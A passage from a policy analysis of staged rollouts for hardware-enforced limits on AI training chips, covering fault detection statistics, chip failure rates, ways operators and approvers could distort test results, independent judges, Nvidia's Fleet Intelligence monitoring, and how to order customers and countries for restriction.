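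Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points, both bets are placed on a loss of 6%, and every reading is exactly 6%. Each reading then multiplies both bets by about 1.65, and they pass 20 after six readings. An ordinary equivalence test would need only three readings, but engineers would have to commit to that number beforehand. The betting method needs more readings because it lets engineers check the results at any time.

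Daily or weekly changes usually affect both groups, and Lindon and Malek use this to test counts of crashes and other events. If the canary and comparison clusters are the same size and the rule causes no failures, each new failure is equally likely to occur in either cluster, whatever the overall rate. In the simplest form of their test, eight failures in a row in the canary cluster would raise an alarm at the 5% level.

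### How many failures are normal

Even without a new rule, chips fail often enough that a small test can miss a serious fault. The table converts several published figures into weekly rates. The first two rows use the failure counts given earlier for Meta and Lablup. The newer Meta figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on the smaller system and estimates a failure every 18 minutes on the larger one.

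| System | Chips | Failures or interruptions per 1,000 chips per week |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Up to 16,384 | 3.3 |
| Lablup, 2025 | 504 | 4.3 |
| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.0, if each server has eight chips |
| Meta, 2026 (estimate) | 100,000 | 5.6 |

The highest rate is almost three times the lowest, so engineers should measure the normal rate on their own machines before the rollout.

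Suppose the canary group has 1,000 chips and normally has 3.3 failures a week. An alarm set at seven failures would go off by chance in about 5% of weeks. If the update doubled the failure rate to 6.6 a week, a one-week test would still miss the fault about half the time. The test would be less reliable if engineers had to estimate the normal rate from an equally small comparison group, because that group's count varies too.

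More chips or more time would make an increase easier to detect. Over four weeks, the same 1,000 chips would reveal a doubling about nine times in ten. Within a week, a 10,000-chip cluster would almost always reveal a doubling, but would reveal a 25% increase only about four times in ten.

Engineers can also count only the kind of failure that the rule is likely to cause. On Meta's 32,000-chip system, about 9% of interruptions were communication timeouts, which a bandwidth limit could plausibly make more common. At that share, 3.3 failures a week would include about 0.3 timeouts. If the rule caused enough extra timeouts to double the total number of failures, there would be about 3.6 timeouts a week. An alarm set at two timeouts a week would detect that increase 87% of the time and go off by chance in fewer than 4% of weeks. Engineers have to choose the category before the test, or they will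 be tempted to pick whichever one happened to rise.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but they often aren't. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted data or invalid numbers to only seven servers. Repeated failures on one bad server in the canary group could be mistaken for a fault in the rule, so engineers should also count how many different servers fail.

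Failures also affect the capacity measurement. On 32,000 chips, recovering from failures took up 3–5% of Meta's computing time, almost as much as the light limit should remove. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would make progress only 44% of the time. Their new method, which keeps most of the chips training while the others recover, raises that to 80%. An operator who adopted it during a rollout could gain more computing capacity than the rule removed.

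### Setting alarms and testing them

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If engineers check eight independent signals at the 5% level, a sound rule has a 34% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Testing each signal at the 0.6% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but each test will then miss more faults. Davidovič and Beyer found that a few good measurements usually work much better than many weak ones.

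Engineers can test the whole procedure before the rollout. Spinnaker can run a judge on past data, so engineers could run the judge on weeks when no rule was in force and count the false alarms. They can also create faults on purpose, as Salpekar and colleagues did when they caused about 1,500 failures in training jobs to test a diagnostic tool. The tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. For a chip rule, engineers could run one test in which the limit never takes effect and another in which it removes twice as much capacity as it should. If the judge approves the rollout in either test, it isn't ready to use.

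### From results to a decision

The table shows one way for approvers to act on the results. They should agree on it before the release, along with the prediction and the margin.

| Result | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loss as predicted, and wrong restrictions within their limits | The rule works | Continue to the next step |
| Interval partly inside the acceptable range | Too little data | Pause at this step and keep measuring |
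| Loss too small, but test jobs slow correctly | Operators have changed their jobs | Recalculate the expected loss from the jobs that ran, and continue if it matches |
| Loss too small, and test jobs run at full speed | The limit isn't working | Pause and repair the update |
| Loss too large, but valid reason records cover it | More jobs in scope than expected, or limits on exempt jobs | Pause and check the limited jobs, then correct the forecast, the update or the rule's text |
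| Loss too large and unexplained | A fault in the update or failing machines | Pause and investigate, and withdraw if the update is the cause and the harm is serious |
| More crashes than the alarm level, or any wrong results that the update causes | A fault | Withdraw from the affected machines |

A pause keeps the current limit in place but does not extend it to more machines. Withdrawal gives back the computing capacity that the approvers meant to restrict, so it is a much larger step than for ordinary software, where restoring the previous version normally just returns users to a service that worked. If the alarm that prompted the withdrawal was false, a developer may use that capacity to finish a training run, and restoring the rule later won't undo the work.

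In the earlier example of the full limit, valid records covered 504,000 of the chip-hours lost in a week, and 84,000 were unexplained. If the rule stays in place for another week while engineers investigate, operators could lose another 84,000 chip-hours to the unexplained fault. Withdrawing the rule for that week would release 504,000 chip-hours to the restricted job, six times as much. This favours pausing the rollout with the rule in place, unless the unexplained loss affects urgent work, such as a hospital's computing. Approvers could also return to the medium limit, or release only the machines that the fault affects.

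Any of these changes requires a new signed update. Approvers could save time by signing a withdrawal in advance, but anyone who obtained it could then lift the limit. The approvers would have to guard it as carefully as their signing keys and give it an early expiry date.

Four rings of two weeks each take eight weeks, but a rule with a one-month lifetime expires after about four. Approvers would have to renew the rule halfway through, or its expiry would ruin the measurement. The renewal should keep the text unchanged and reach both groups at the same time, so that it doesn't create a new difference between them. With a three-month lifetime, the same rollout would leave about five weeks for pauses and repairs.

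## When those being measured gain from the result

In an ordinary software release, the engineers who test an update and the operators who run it both want a version that works. A restrictive rule gives them opposing interests. In the example's first cluster, the operator loses 504,000 chip-hours a week under the full limit. If a chip-hour rents for $2, that is about $1 million a week, so the operator gains if approvers judge the rule faulty, whether or not it is. The approvers gain if faults are mistaken for intended restrictions, because admitting to a bad update would embarrass them, and a state that competes with the operator's country might welcome the extra loss.

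When a rule fails to restrict anything, the operator and the approvers may both prefer to keep quiet, because the operator keeps its capacity and the approvers can announce a success. Outsiders may have to find the failure, as two technology websites did when Nvidia's mining limit stopped working.

### Distortions and safeguards

No published chip proposal explains how to run a staged test when the parties want different results. Most of the safeguards in the table are inferences from how researchers run experiments.

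| Distortion | Who could gain | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Both sides | Readings that the chip signs and numbers | Extra hardware, and records that operators want to keep secret |
| Exaggerated complaints | Operators | Audits of a random sample | Reviewers' time, and access to private jobs |
| Unrepresentative jobs | Both sides | Random choice between similar clusters | With so few clusters, chance differences remain |
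| Work brought forward | Operators | Short gaps between rings | Less time to find faults |
| Thresholds changed after the data arrive | Both sides | Criteria published in advance, and an independent judge | Less room to respond to surprises, and a judge whom both sides must accept and pay |

Someone can change a verdict by choosing which genuine readings to submit. Suppose the true loss of computing capacity is 6%, the acceptable range is 4.5–7.5%, and daily readings have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An operator who submitted only the highest four of eight readings would report a loss of about 8.2% on average, and the rule would fail. If a fault had raised the true loss to 8%, approvers who submitted only the lowest four would report about 5.8% on average, and the rule would pass.

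A signature stops people from altering a reading but not from withholding it. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, the guarantee processor signs a certificate and the chip's owner decides whether to show it. A judge would therefore need readings at fixed times, with serial numbers that expose any gap.

The judge must also decide how to count chips that send no readings. Counting them as idle is cautious when everyone wants a sound release, but here it rewards an operator whose chips stop sending readings. If 200 of a cluster's 10,000 chips sent no readings and the others lost 6% of their capacity, the total loss would be 7.9% if the 200 are counted as idle and 5.9% if they are counted as unaffected. The judge could calculate both figures and pause the rollout if only one passes.

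Complaints need a different check, because an operator loses little by calling every slowdown an emergency. If reviewers examined 40 of 200 complaints at random and upheld 10, about 50 of the 200 would probably be valid, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 25 to 75. This estimate may be enough to judge the rule, but the other 160 complainants would still need someone to hear their appeals.

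Operators could also fill a test cluster with the jobs the limit hurts most, and approvers could choose a cluster it hurts least. A public coin toss between the two clusters with a 6,000-chip job, held after both operators have filed their plans, would keep either side from choosing which one is tested. The clusters would still differ, so the judge would have to compare each one with its own past performance.

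Publishing the criteria in advance also has a drawback, because operators learn how large an apparent loss would stop the rule. Approvers could instead keep the criteria secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of them, as they could with the prediction, but then operators could not object to unfair criteria in time. An independent judge could review the secret text for the operators.

### Who could act as judge

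*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines related systems for checking whether exported chips are where they should be. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers that locate the chips.

A national regulator could appoint a judge in the same way. This is harder between rival states, and Petrie and Aarne warn that there may be no organisation that all parties would trust to look so deeply into their AI programmes. A panel with members from each side could be used instead, but it might deadlock. The approvers' members would have little reason to compromise if the limit stays in place during a deadlock, as would the operators' members if it lifts. Before the release, the parties would need to agree on how to resolve deadlocks, perhaps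 by naming an outsider to break ties.

### Work brought forward

A staged rollout gives operators in the later rings time to prepare. If approvers restrict one ring every two weeks, the fourth ring runs without the limit for six weeks longer than the first. A state that delays installing the rule gains time in the same way.

Suppose a 10,000-chip cluster in the fourth ring uses 6,000 chips for a large training job and the rest for exempt work that can wait. The operator moves 3,000 chips from the exempt work to the training job. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the job completes nine weeks' worth of training in those six weeks. The extra three weeks' worth would have taken the original 6,000 chips six weeks at half speed. The operator has kept about 3 million chip-hours of training outside the limit without breaking any rule.

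Moving training forward before the limit arrives also distorts the measurements. Suppose the comparison cluster normally does 9,000 chips' worth of work, and its operator fills the 1,000 idle chips with training planned for later. The gap between the two clusters grows by 1,000 chips' worth, so the test overstates the loss, although the rule has removed no more than before. When the limit later reaches the comparison cluster, less large training remains there, so the test understates what the rule removes.

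An unrestricted cluster can get busier because its own users run jobs ahead of schedule or because of spillover from restricted machines. A judge could tell the two apart by comparing the jobs with plans that operators filed before the approvers announced the rule.

With three days between rings, the last ring would wait nine days instead of six weeks, and the operator in the example could bring forward only about 650,000 chip-hours. But three days would rarely be enough to test whether the loss matches the prediction. In the earlier example, each group needed about 18 daily readings, even though the readings were fairly steady. Approvers could find as many faults as possible with test jobs and the non-binding stage, then move quickly once the limit binds.

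If the rule caps total computation and the chips' meters are already running, approvers could also count operations from the day they announce the cap, so that early work uses up the allowance. This wouldn't help with a rule that halves a job's speed, because such a rule sets no allowance.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Some cheating is harder to detect because the product behaves correctly whenever someone tests it. Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the company admitted to installing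 the software in nearly half a million vehicles. The cars came from model years 2009 to 2015, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* by the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

The official tests did not detect the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised doubts in 2014 about the cars' emissions on the road. The EPA and California regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests.

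The equivalent on a chip would be a limit that slows the engineers' test jobs but not real ones. A manufacturer whose customers want unrestricted chips could have a motive to build one. In a rollout, the test jobs would slow correctly, but total computing capacity would fall by too little. The same thing happens when operators shrink their jobs to stay outside the rule.

Engineers would then recalculate the expected loss from the jobs that ran. If the records showed a 6,000-chip training job in the first cluster, the expected loss would be 30%, and a measured loss near zero would expose the problem. If false records showed the job on 5,000 chips, the expected loss would also be zero, and the rule would pass. The judge therefore needs evidence about real jobs that neither comes from the operator nor depends on the limit under test.

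Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act lists only "periodic" on-site audits, because companies could move incriminating equipment before an auditor arrives. Rehman wants inspections at random times or at very short notice. Test jobs should also be unannounced and closely resemble ordinary training. But surprise tests disrupt the operator's schedule, and realistic ones may require access to private code.

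### Which readings to trust

Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent kinds of readings, so that a cheat would have to falsify all of them. Power consumption is especially useful because it is hard to fake without physically modifying the equipment. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they raise false alarms.

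A sensor's location also affects how far a judge can trust it. A reading from inside the tamper-proof enclosure is harder to falsify than one from the server's management module, which is easy to replace and sits outside the main data path. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations and memory accesses. But those counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest of three ways to meter computing against someone determined to cheat.

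Operators also need protection from the approvers, because a guarantee processor could contain a hidden way to spy on jobs or disable chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree.

All this adds to the price of a data centre. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the largest acceptable cost increase is 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where regulations require the hardware and 20% with high-level support.

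### What the judge needs to know

The judge needs details of individual computing jobs that operators want to hide from competitors and foreign governments. With FlexHEG, the judge could get answers to some questions without operators disclosing the underlying data. The table applies the design to a staged rollout.

| Question | Could flexHEG answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the chips run the right version of the rule? | Yes, with a signed statement |
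| How much computing did the limit remove from a cluster? | Yes, as a total from the chips' reason records |
| Did a training run stay below its cap? | Yes, without revealing the model |
| Was a limited job really training? | Only as reliably as the chip classifies jobs |
| Did work move to chips without guarantee processors? | No |
| Why did an operator shrink or postpone a job? | No |
| What would the operator have run without the rule? | No |

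Even a total can reveal a secret when a cluster has only one large job. If the rule halves that job's speed and the weekly report shows a loss of 504,000 chip-hours, anyone can work out that the job used about a million chip-hours, or 6,000 chips running all week. The predicted loss of 30% would reveal the same thing before the test began. Approvers could publish one figure for several clusters, but then only the judge could check each cluster. They could also release a signed statement that the loss was within range, but then other states could not apply a stricter margin.

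The judge would need interviews, filed plans and outside records for the questions that can't be answered with flexHEG. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, hardware and power use for billing, and Ansari rates these data as usable now. These records are harder for a cloud company to inflate because customers have a reason to dispute charges for computing they didn't receive. But each company's records cover only its own services, and a developer that owns its chips may have no billing records.

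### What deployed chips report in 2026

Governments still depend heavily on what companies tell them. Ansari reviewed arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures for training computation and had no independent technical way to check them.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects more detailed data from chips in use. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and stressed that its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. A small program on each server reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, activity, errors and reasons for slowing down, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says that the program cannot change a server's settings, and that its code is open so that customers can check what it collects.

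On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use software that verifies the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the wider compliance programme is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

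Companies may accept monitoring if it helps them get chips. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, worries that the new US rules could slow business with honest customers, but says his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers win approval. The demands on companies may also grow, since Representative Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America.

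Control over the data is divided between operators, who run the servers where the program collects its readings, and Nvidia, which runs the cloud service that receives them. Each GPU can sign evidence about its firmware and configuration, which another Nvidia service compares with Nvidia's reference values. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not the older Hopper chips, such as the H100.

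Nvidia describes signatures only for the evidence that a chip is genuine and has approved firmware, not for readings of speed or reasons for slowing down. Passing this check therefore does not prove that a chip's reported speed is correct. The program also collects data about machines, not the purpose of their jobs. In a staged rollout, a judge could see from these data that 6,000 chips had slowed down, but would have to ask the operator whether they were training a model or simulating the climate.

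## Which customers should be restricted first

The first customers restricted under a chip rule face the risk of bugs, and they also lose computing capacity while their competitors keep theirs. Early users of ordinary software take the same risk but get the improvement before anyone else. None of the chip proposals specifies which customers should go first, so the options below are inferences from software releases, medical trials and rotating power cuts.

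### What an early place costs

Every customer with a job in scope will eventually come under the limit. The cost of an early place is therefore what a customer loses before the limit reaches the last ring:

**Burden = chips in scope × depth of the limit × days restricted early**

Suppose a firm trains a model on 10,000 chips, and the limit halves its speed 42 days before it reaches the last ring. The burden is 10,000 × 0.5 × 42 = 210,000 chip-days, or about 5 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a rental price of $2.95 an hour for an Nvidia H100 in the week to November 28, so the firm would lose computing worth about $14.9 million. With newer B200 chips, at $9.52 an hour, the loss would be about $48 million.

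Tightening the limit in steps reduces the firm's loss of computing capacity. If the firm spent two weeks at each of the 10%, 25% and 50% limits, it would lose 119,000 chip-days, 43% fewer than if it spent all six weeks at the 50% limit.

The firm can also reduce the loss by running its job on only 5,000 chips, just outside the rule, and using the other 5,000 for something else. But the formula leaves out the firm's position relative to its competitors. In 42 days at half speed, it completes 21 days' worth of training, which puts it three weeks behind an identical rival in the last ring. A three-week delay to an important product could cost far more than the rent on the chips.

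### The possible orders

| Who goes first | Who pays | What the test learns | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker or the approvers | Shareholders or taxpayers | Obvious faults, and more if they train large models | The owners want the update to pass |
| Paid volunteers | Whoever funds the payments | Little, unless they run large training jobs | Firms with nothing to lose will apply |
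| The smallest customers | Firms that the final rule would spare | How chips treat many different jobs, under a lowered threshold | They pay for a rule aimed at others |
| The largest customers | Leading developers | How the real rule affects real jobs | Their rivals gain |
| Customers drawn by lottery | Whoever draws an early place | A fair comparison, if there are enough clusters | The chances are equal but the losses are not |
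| An equal share of every customer | Everyone | Little about the largest jobs | Customers can move work between their own machines |
| A different customer at each update | Each customer in turn | As much as that customer's jobs allow | A later turn may never come |

### The rule-makers' own machines, and volunteers

Software companies usually release a new version to their own teams first. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, recommends this where appropriate, followed by a release to a limited number of customers that expands as the company's confidence grows.

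For a chip rule, the internal teams would be those running the chipmaker's own clusters or the approvers' government supercomputers. Restricting them first would show that the approvers accept the limit themselves and expose crashes before they hurt a customer. But these machines may run few of the jobs that the rule targets, especially where queue rules keep jobs short, as on Perlmutter. Approvers who own the machines and want the rollout to succeed also have reason to overlook faults, so an outside judge is needed even at this stage.

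CISA also suggests that companies let customers choose between "Stable" and "Early Access" groups, so that people who tolerate more risk get new features sooner. A restrictive rule brings no new features, so approvers would have to pay volunteers instead. The payment would appeal most to firms that would lose little capacity. A firm whose 10,000 chips only answer users' requests could collect it for six weeks without losing any capacity, and approvers would learn nothing from its machines about how the rule affects training.

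Approvers could accept only volunteer firms that already have a large training job under way and pay them for each chip-hour lost. But a firm could start or enlarge a job just to be paid for its slowdown. Approvers could prevent this by basing the payment on training plans that the firm filed before the offer.

### Small customers or large ones

Small customers are attractive for a test because there are more of them. If approvers lower the threshold to 100 chips and restrict 50 firms that each train on 200 chips, the test covers 10,000 chips and gives engineers 50 separate results. Restricting one large firm with 10,000 chips would give them only one.

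Lowered thresholds should last only as long as engineers need to check whether the chips recognise jobs correctly. Over 42 days, each small firm would lose 4,200 chip-days, worth about $297,000 at the H100 price, even though the final rule would never restrict a job on 200 chips. The large firm would lose capacity only a few weeks before the rule would have taken it anyway. A three-day test would be long enough for the check and would cost each small firm about $21,000.

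Starting with the largest customers applies the limit to the jobs it is meant for, and these firms can best afford engineers to investigate a fault. But there may be only two or three of them, and they are likely to compete directly. The first one restricted falls behind the others and will suspect that a rival or a hostile government chose it. Approvers can address that suspicion by choosing at random from all firms with a suitable training job.

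### Drawing lots

Medical researchers use a similar arrangement called a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets a treatment but the starting order is random. *Implementation of evidence-based antenatal care in Mozambique* describes a plan to improve care at ten clinics. Researchers would observe all ten for two months and then start the new care at one clinic every two months, in random order. The last clinic would begin 18 months after the first, and until then it would serve as a comparison for the clinics that had already started.

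A random order stops anyone from putting the easiest cases first. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* argues for randomising. It discusses a hospital study whose researchers planned to introduce a programme on antibiotic use in four wards without randomising the order, partly because they thought that doing so would add little rigour. If approvers began with the firms best able to adapt, the early results would make the chip rule look less disruptive than it would be for everyone else.

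Researchers often defend the stepped-wedge design as fair because everyone eventually gets the treatment. The review *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* found this defence, together with a prior belief that the treatment worked, in 13 of 31 articles published between 2010 and 2014. It found no ethical argument that explains why researchers may delay a treatment if they may not withhold it.

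A restrictive rule puts the customers who receive it first at a disadvantage, so approvers owe them an explanation. A reasonable one is that releasing the rule in stages limits the harm from a faulty update. But this justifies a gap between rings only while engineers are still learning from it. Once they have enough data, the first firm loses another 35,000 chip-days for no benefit with each further week of delay.

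The review also points out that some patients never get the intervention because they leave before their group's turn. Similarly, a developer that finishes its training run before the limit applies to it escapes the rule for that run, so a late place in the rollout can be worth more than the formula predicts.

### Do people object to the lottery itself?

A fair draw may still be unpopular. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of policy and practice. Participants often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better.

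Psychologists disagree about what this means. If 20% of people dislike A and a different 20% dislike B, up to 40% might object to an experiment that uses both, even if none of them minds experiments. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that the original analysis had a statistical problem, and that correcting it removed the effect in all seven scenarios they tested. Their research had found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike the worse of its two options.

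In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) ran five more studies in which each participant judged both the policies and the experiment, and found that some people object to an experiment while approving of both its options. Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a direct replication of the earlier work, but concluded from six modified versions that it was "neither generalizable nor robust". In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that those versions had changed too much, for instance by using six measures of opinion instead of one. The effect seems to be real in some settings, but nobody can yet say how common it is.

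None of this research involved a choice between being restricted and being left alone. Operators who draw an early place lose computing capacity sooner, so they have a reason to object even if they don't mind randomisation. The studies are more relevant to legislators and the public, who might accept the rule but dislike a lottery. A Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by Meyer suggests telling patients that doctors don't know which treatment is better and asking for their help. Approvers could likewise explain that they have decided on the rule but don't yet know whether the update applies it correctly.

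That distinction could also matter in court. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a two-year pilot on the fees that stock exchanges charge. One group of stocks would keep the existing cap of 0.3 cents per share, another would have a cap of 0.1 cents, and a third would keep the 0.3-cent cap but lose the rebates that exchanges pay to some traders. The SEC would have picked 1,460 stocks at random for the two test groups, according to Courthouse News.

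The exchanges sued and won in 2020, when a federal appeals court held that the SEC had no authority to issue a "one-off" regulation merely to find out whether there was a problem to regulate (Garcia, 2025, *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*). One judge, however, wrote that the agency could run experimental pilots if it justified them better (Sherry, 2020, *Court vacates SEC's NMS transaction fee pilot*). The SEC then lowered the cap to 0.1 cents for all stocks priced at $1 or more, and in October 2025 the same court upheld the change.

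These decisions concern only one American agency and its governing laws, but they suggest that it would be safer for approvers to adopt the rule for everyone first and use the lottery only to decide when it applies to each customer.

### Equal shares and taking turns

A lottery gives every firm the same chance of being restricted first, but the firms' losses are very unequal. Suppose four firms with 10,000 chips each are assigned to four rings, one firm per ring, that start two weeks apart. The firm in the first ring loses 210,000 chip-days and the firm in the last loses none. If approvers instead restricted a quarter of every firm's chips at each step, each firm would lose 105,000 chip-days.

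Restricting the same share of every firm's chips would ruin the test, although it looks fairer. A quarter of each firm's chips is only 2,500, so no job confined to them could exceed the 5,000-chip threshold. Larger jobs would run on both restricted and unrestricted chips, and each firm could move work between its own machines without asking anyone. Equal shares would suit only firms with several large clusters, which could put one cluster into each rollout ring.

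When electricity runs short, utilities cut off one block of customers, usually for an hour or two, then restore its power and cut off the next. The Californian utility PG&E prints each customer's block on the bill. Hospitals, fire stations and other essential services are normally exempt. Many of their neighbours are exempt too, because the utility switches whole circuits and cannot cut off a house without also cutting off a hospital on the same circuit.

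Exempting essential customers from power cuts can prevent utilities from rotating the cuts among everyone else. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts. Some utilities had too few circuits left to rotate after setting aside those with essential customers, so some households went without power for days while others never lost it. Utilities also cut power to natural gas facilities that nobody had registered as essential, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations and made the shortage worse.

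A chip rule can avoid part of this problem because a guarantee processor can limit one job without limiting another. Approvers should exempt particular jobs, such as a hospital's, rather than the whole cluster or company that runs them. Otherwise a developer could protect its training run by hosting a hospital's software next to it. Before the first ring, approvers should also list the essential jobs, including less obvious ones that other services depend on.

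Firms could take turns being restricted first, changing places between updates. Hourly turns would be too short, because a training run lasts for weeks and a test needs time to produce results. With four firms and four updates, each firm would occupy each ring once. If the approvers tightened the rule every three months, a full cycle would take a year. The firms would bear equal burdens only if every update removed the same amount of computing capacity.

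A running account of each firm's losses would work better when updates are unequal. Approvers could record the losses in chip-days and start the next rollout with the firm that had lost the least so far, drawing lots to break ties. But that firm would know its turn was coming and could bring its training forward.

### Compensation

Payments between firms can even out the losses within a single rollout. In the four-firm example, the average burden is 105,000 chip-days, and firms that lose more could receive money from firms that lose less. The table uses the H100 price of $2.95 an hour.

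| Ring | Days restricted early | Burden in chip-days | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 210,000 | Receives $7.4 million |
| Second | 28 | 140,000 | Receives $2.5 million |
| Third | 14 | 70,000 | Pays $2.5 million |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | Pays $7.4 million |

The payments add up to zero, so the approvers need no budget for them. Firms would also have less reason to fight for a late place in the order, although the first firm would still lose three weeks.

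The firms would need to agree on a price beforehand, because published prices differ widely. In mid-October 2026, actual H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For 5 million chip-hours, the difference is about $4 million.

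S&P Global introduced a more neutral benchmark in December, when it began publishing 16 daily price assessments for four types of Nvidia chip, according to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. They cover both on-demand service and cheaper service that the provider may interrupt, with prices per chip-hour and per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. The on-demand price per chip-hour fits a training job best, because such a job needs all its chips at once and produces no tokens for sale. The choice of unit matters because chip rental prices rose during 2026 while token prices plunged, according to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

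Paying compensation too early could also spoil the test. If approvers paid the first firm immediately, it could rent 2.5 million chip-hours in a cluster not yet under the limit and continue training there. Approvers should therefore wait to pay until the limit covers the last ring of customers.

Losses from a fault should be treated separately, because no customer should have to bear them at any stage. In the earlier example, 84,000 chip-hours a week were unexplained, which would cost about $248,000 at the H100 price. If the update caused the loss, the approvers or the chipmaker should pay the full amount. This would give them a reason to repair faults quickly but also to deny that faults exist, so the independent judge should decide which losses qualify.

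### Notice and appeal

Customers need to know when the limit will reach them, how it will affect their computing jobs and whom to call if something goes wrong. CISA advises companies to plan how they will notify customers of a serious problem, including its effects and the expected time to fix it, and to check that their contact details are current. Approvers can follow this advice for faults, but early notice of the limit itself would give firms time to rush their training through. A few days' notice would be enough to save a copy of the model and adjust timeouts, but not to complete weeks of extra work.

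A customer may also want to appeal against its place in the order, but an appeal is useful only if reviewers decide it before the limit begins. Under the limit, the firm with 10,000 chips loses 120,000 chip-hours a day, worth about $354,000, so a two-week review would cost it almost $5 million even if it won its appeal.

Reviewers could decide appeals quickly if the grounds were narrow. Danger to patients or to an essential service is a good reason to postpone the limit, but falling behind competitors is not, because every firm in the first ring could claim that and compensation already covers part of the loss. When an appeal succeeds, approvers should draw a replacement from the remaining firms with suitable jobs. Otherwise, the first ring would shrink and increasingly consist of firms with weaker lawyers.

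## Which countries should be restricted first

Money can make up for much of what a firm loses by going first, but a country that falls behind a rival may not accept payment for it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two major powers that have signed an AI agreement. Either power could break the agreement and race for dominance. The model gives the agreement a value of 1 to each side, and gives a value of zero both to losing the race and to a catastrophe that harms everyone. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement as long as:

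**value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance that the first side to break away wins < 1**

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as that chance stays below 74%. If winning is worth 2, that chance has to stay below 56%.

The model wasn't designed for staged rollouts, but it suggests why the order of restriction matters. Suppose the last country to be restricted could use its extra weeks of training to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If winning is worth 1.5, breaking away is worth 0.81 and the country does better to stay. If winning is worth 2, breaking away is worth 1.08 and the country does better to leave, so restricting it last has made the agreement unstable.

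### The country that installs last

Aarne and Petrie warn that if one state quietly delayed installing an update until the others had installed it, only that state could break the new rules.

If each update lasts three months, the delay could be almost 90 days. In that time, a 6,000-chip training job in the country restricted later would do 90 days' work, compared with 45 days' work for an identical job under the limit.

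A country with a veto could make its advantage permanent. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign any change that would stop it. They think even the possibility of this could make such agreements unacceptable to key states. If each ring of a staged rollout needed new signatures, the last country could gain a similar advantage without breaking into any chips. It could wait until the others were restricted and then refuse to sign for its own ring.

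Approvers should sign the whole schedule before the limit takes effect in the first group of countries. They also need to agree on what happens during a pause, because keeping the limit on the first group while the rollout is paused helps the countries not yet covered. One option is to lift the limit everywhere if a pause lasts longer than, say, two weeks.

### Two versions at the same time

An approver could also cheat by secretly extending the old version for some of its own data centres. The chips there would have no way of knowing that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies, each with a weakness:

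- Approvers could require more signatures for an extension. With only three approvers, however, any requirement above half would let two of them threaten to block an extension unless the third gave in to their demands.
- Chips could report which version they are running, but a country might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre.
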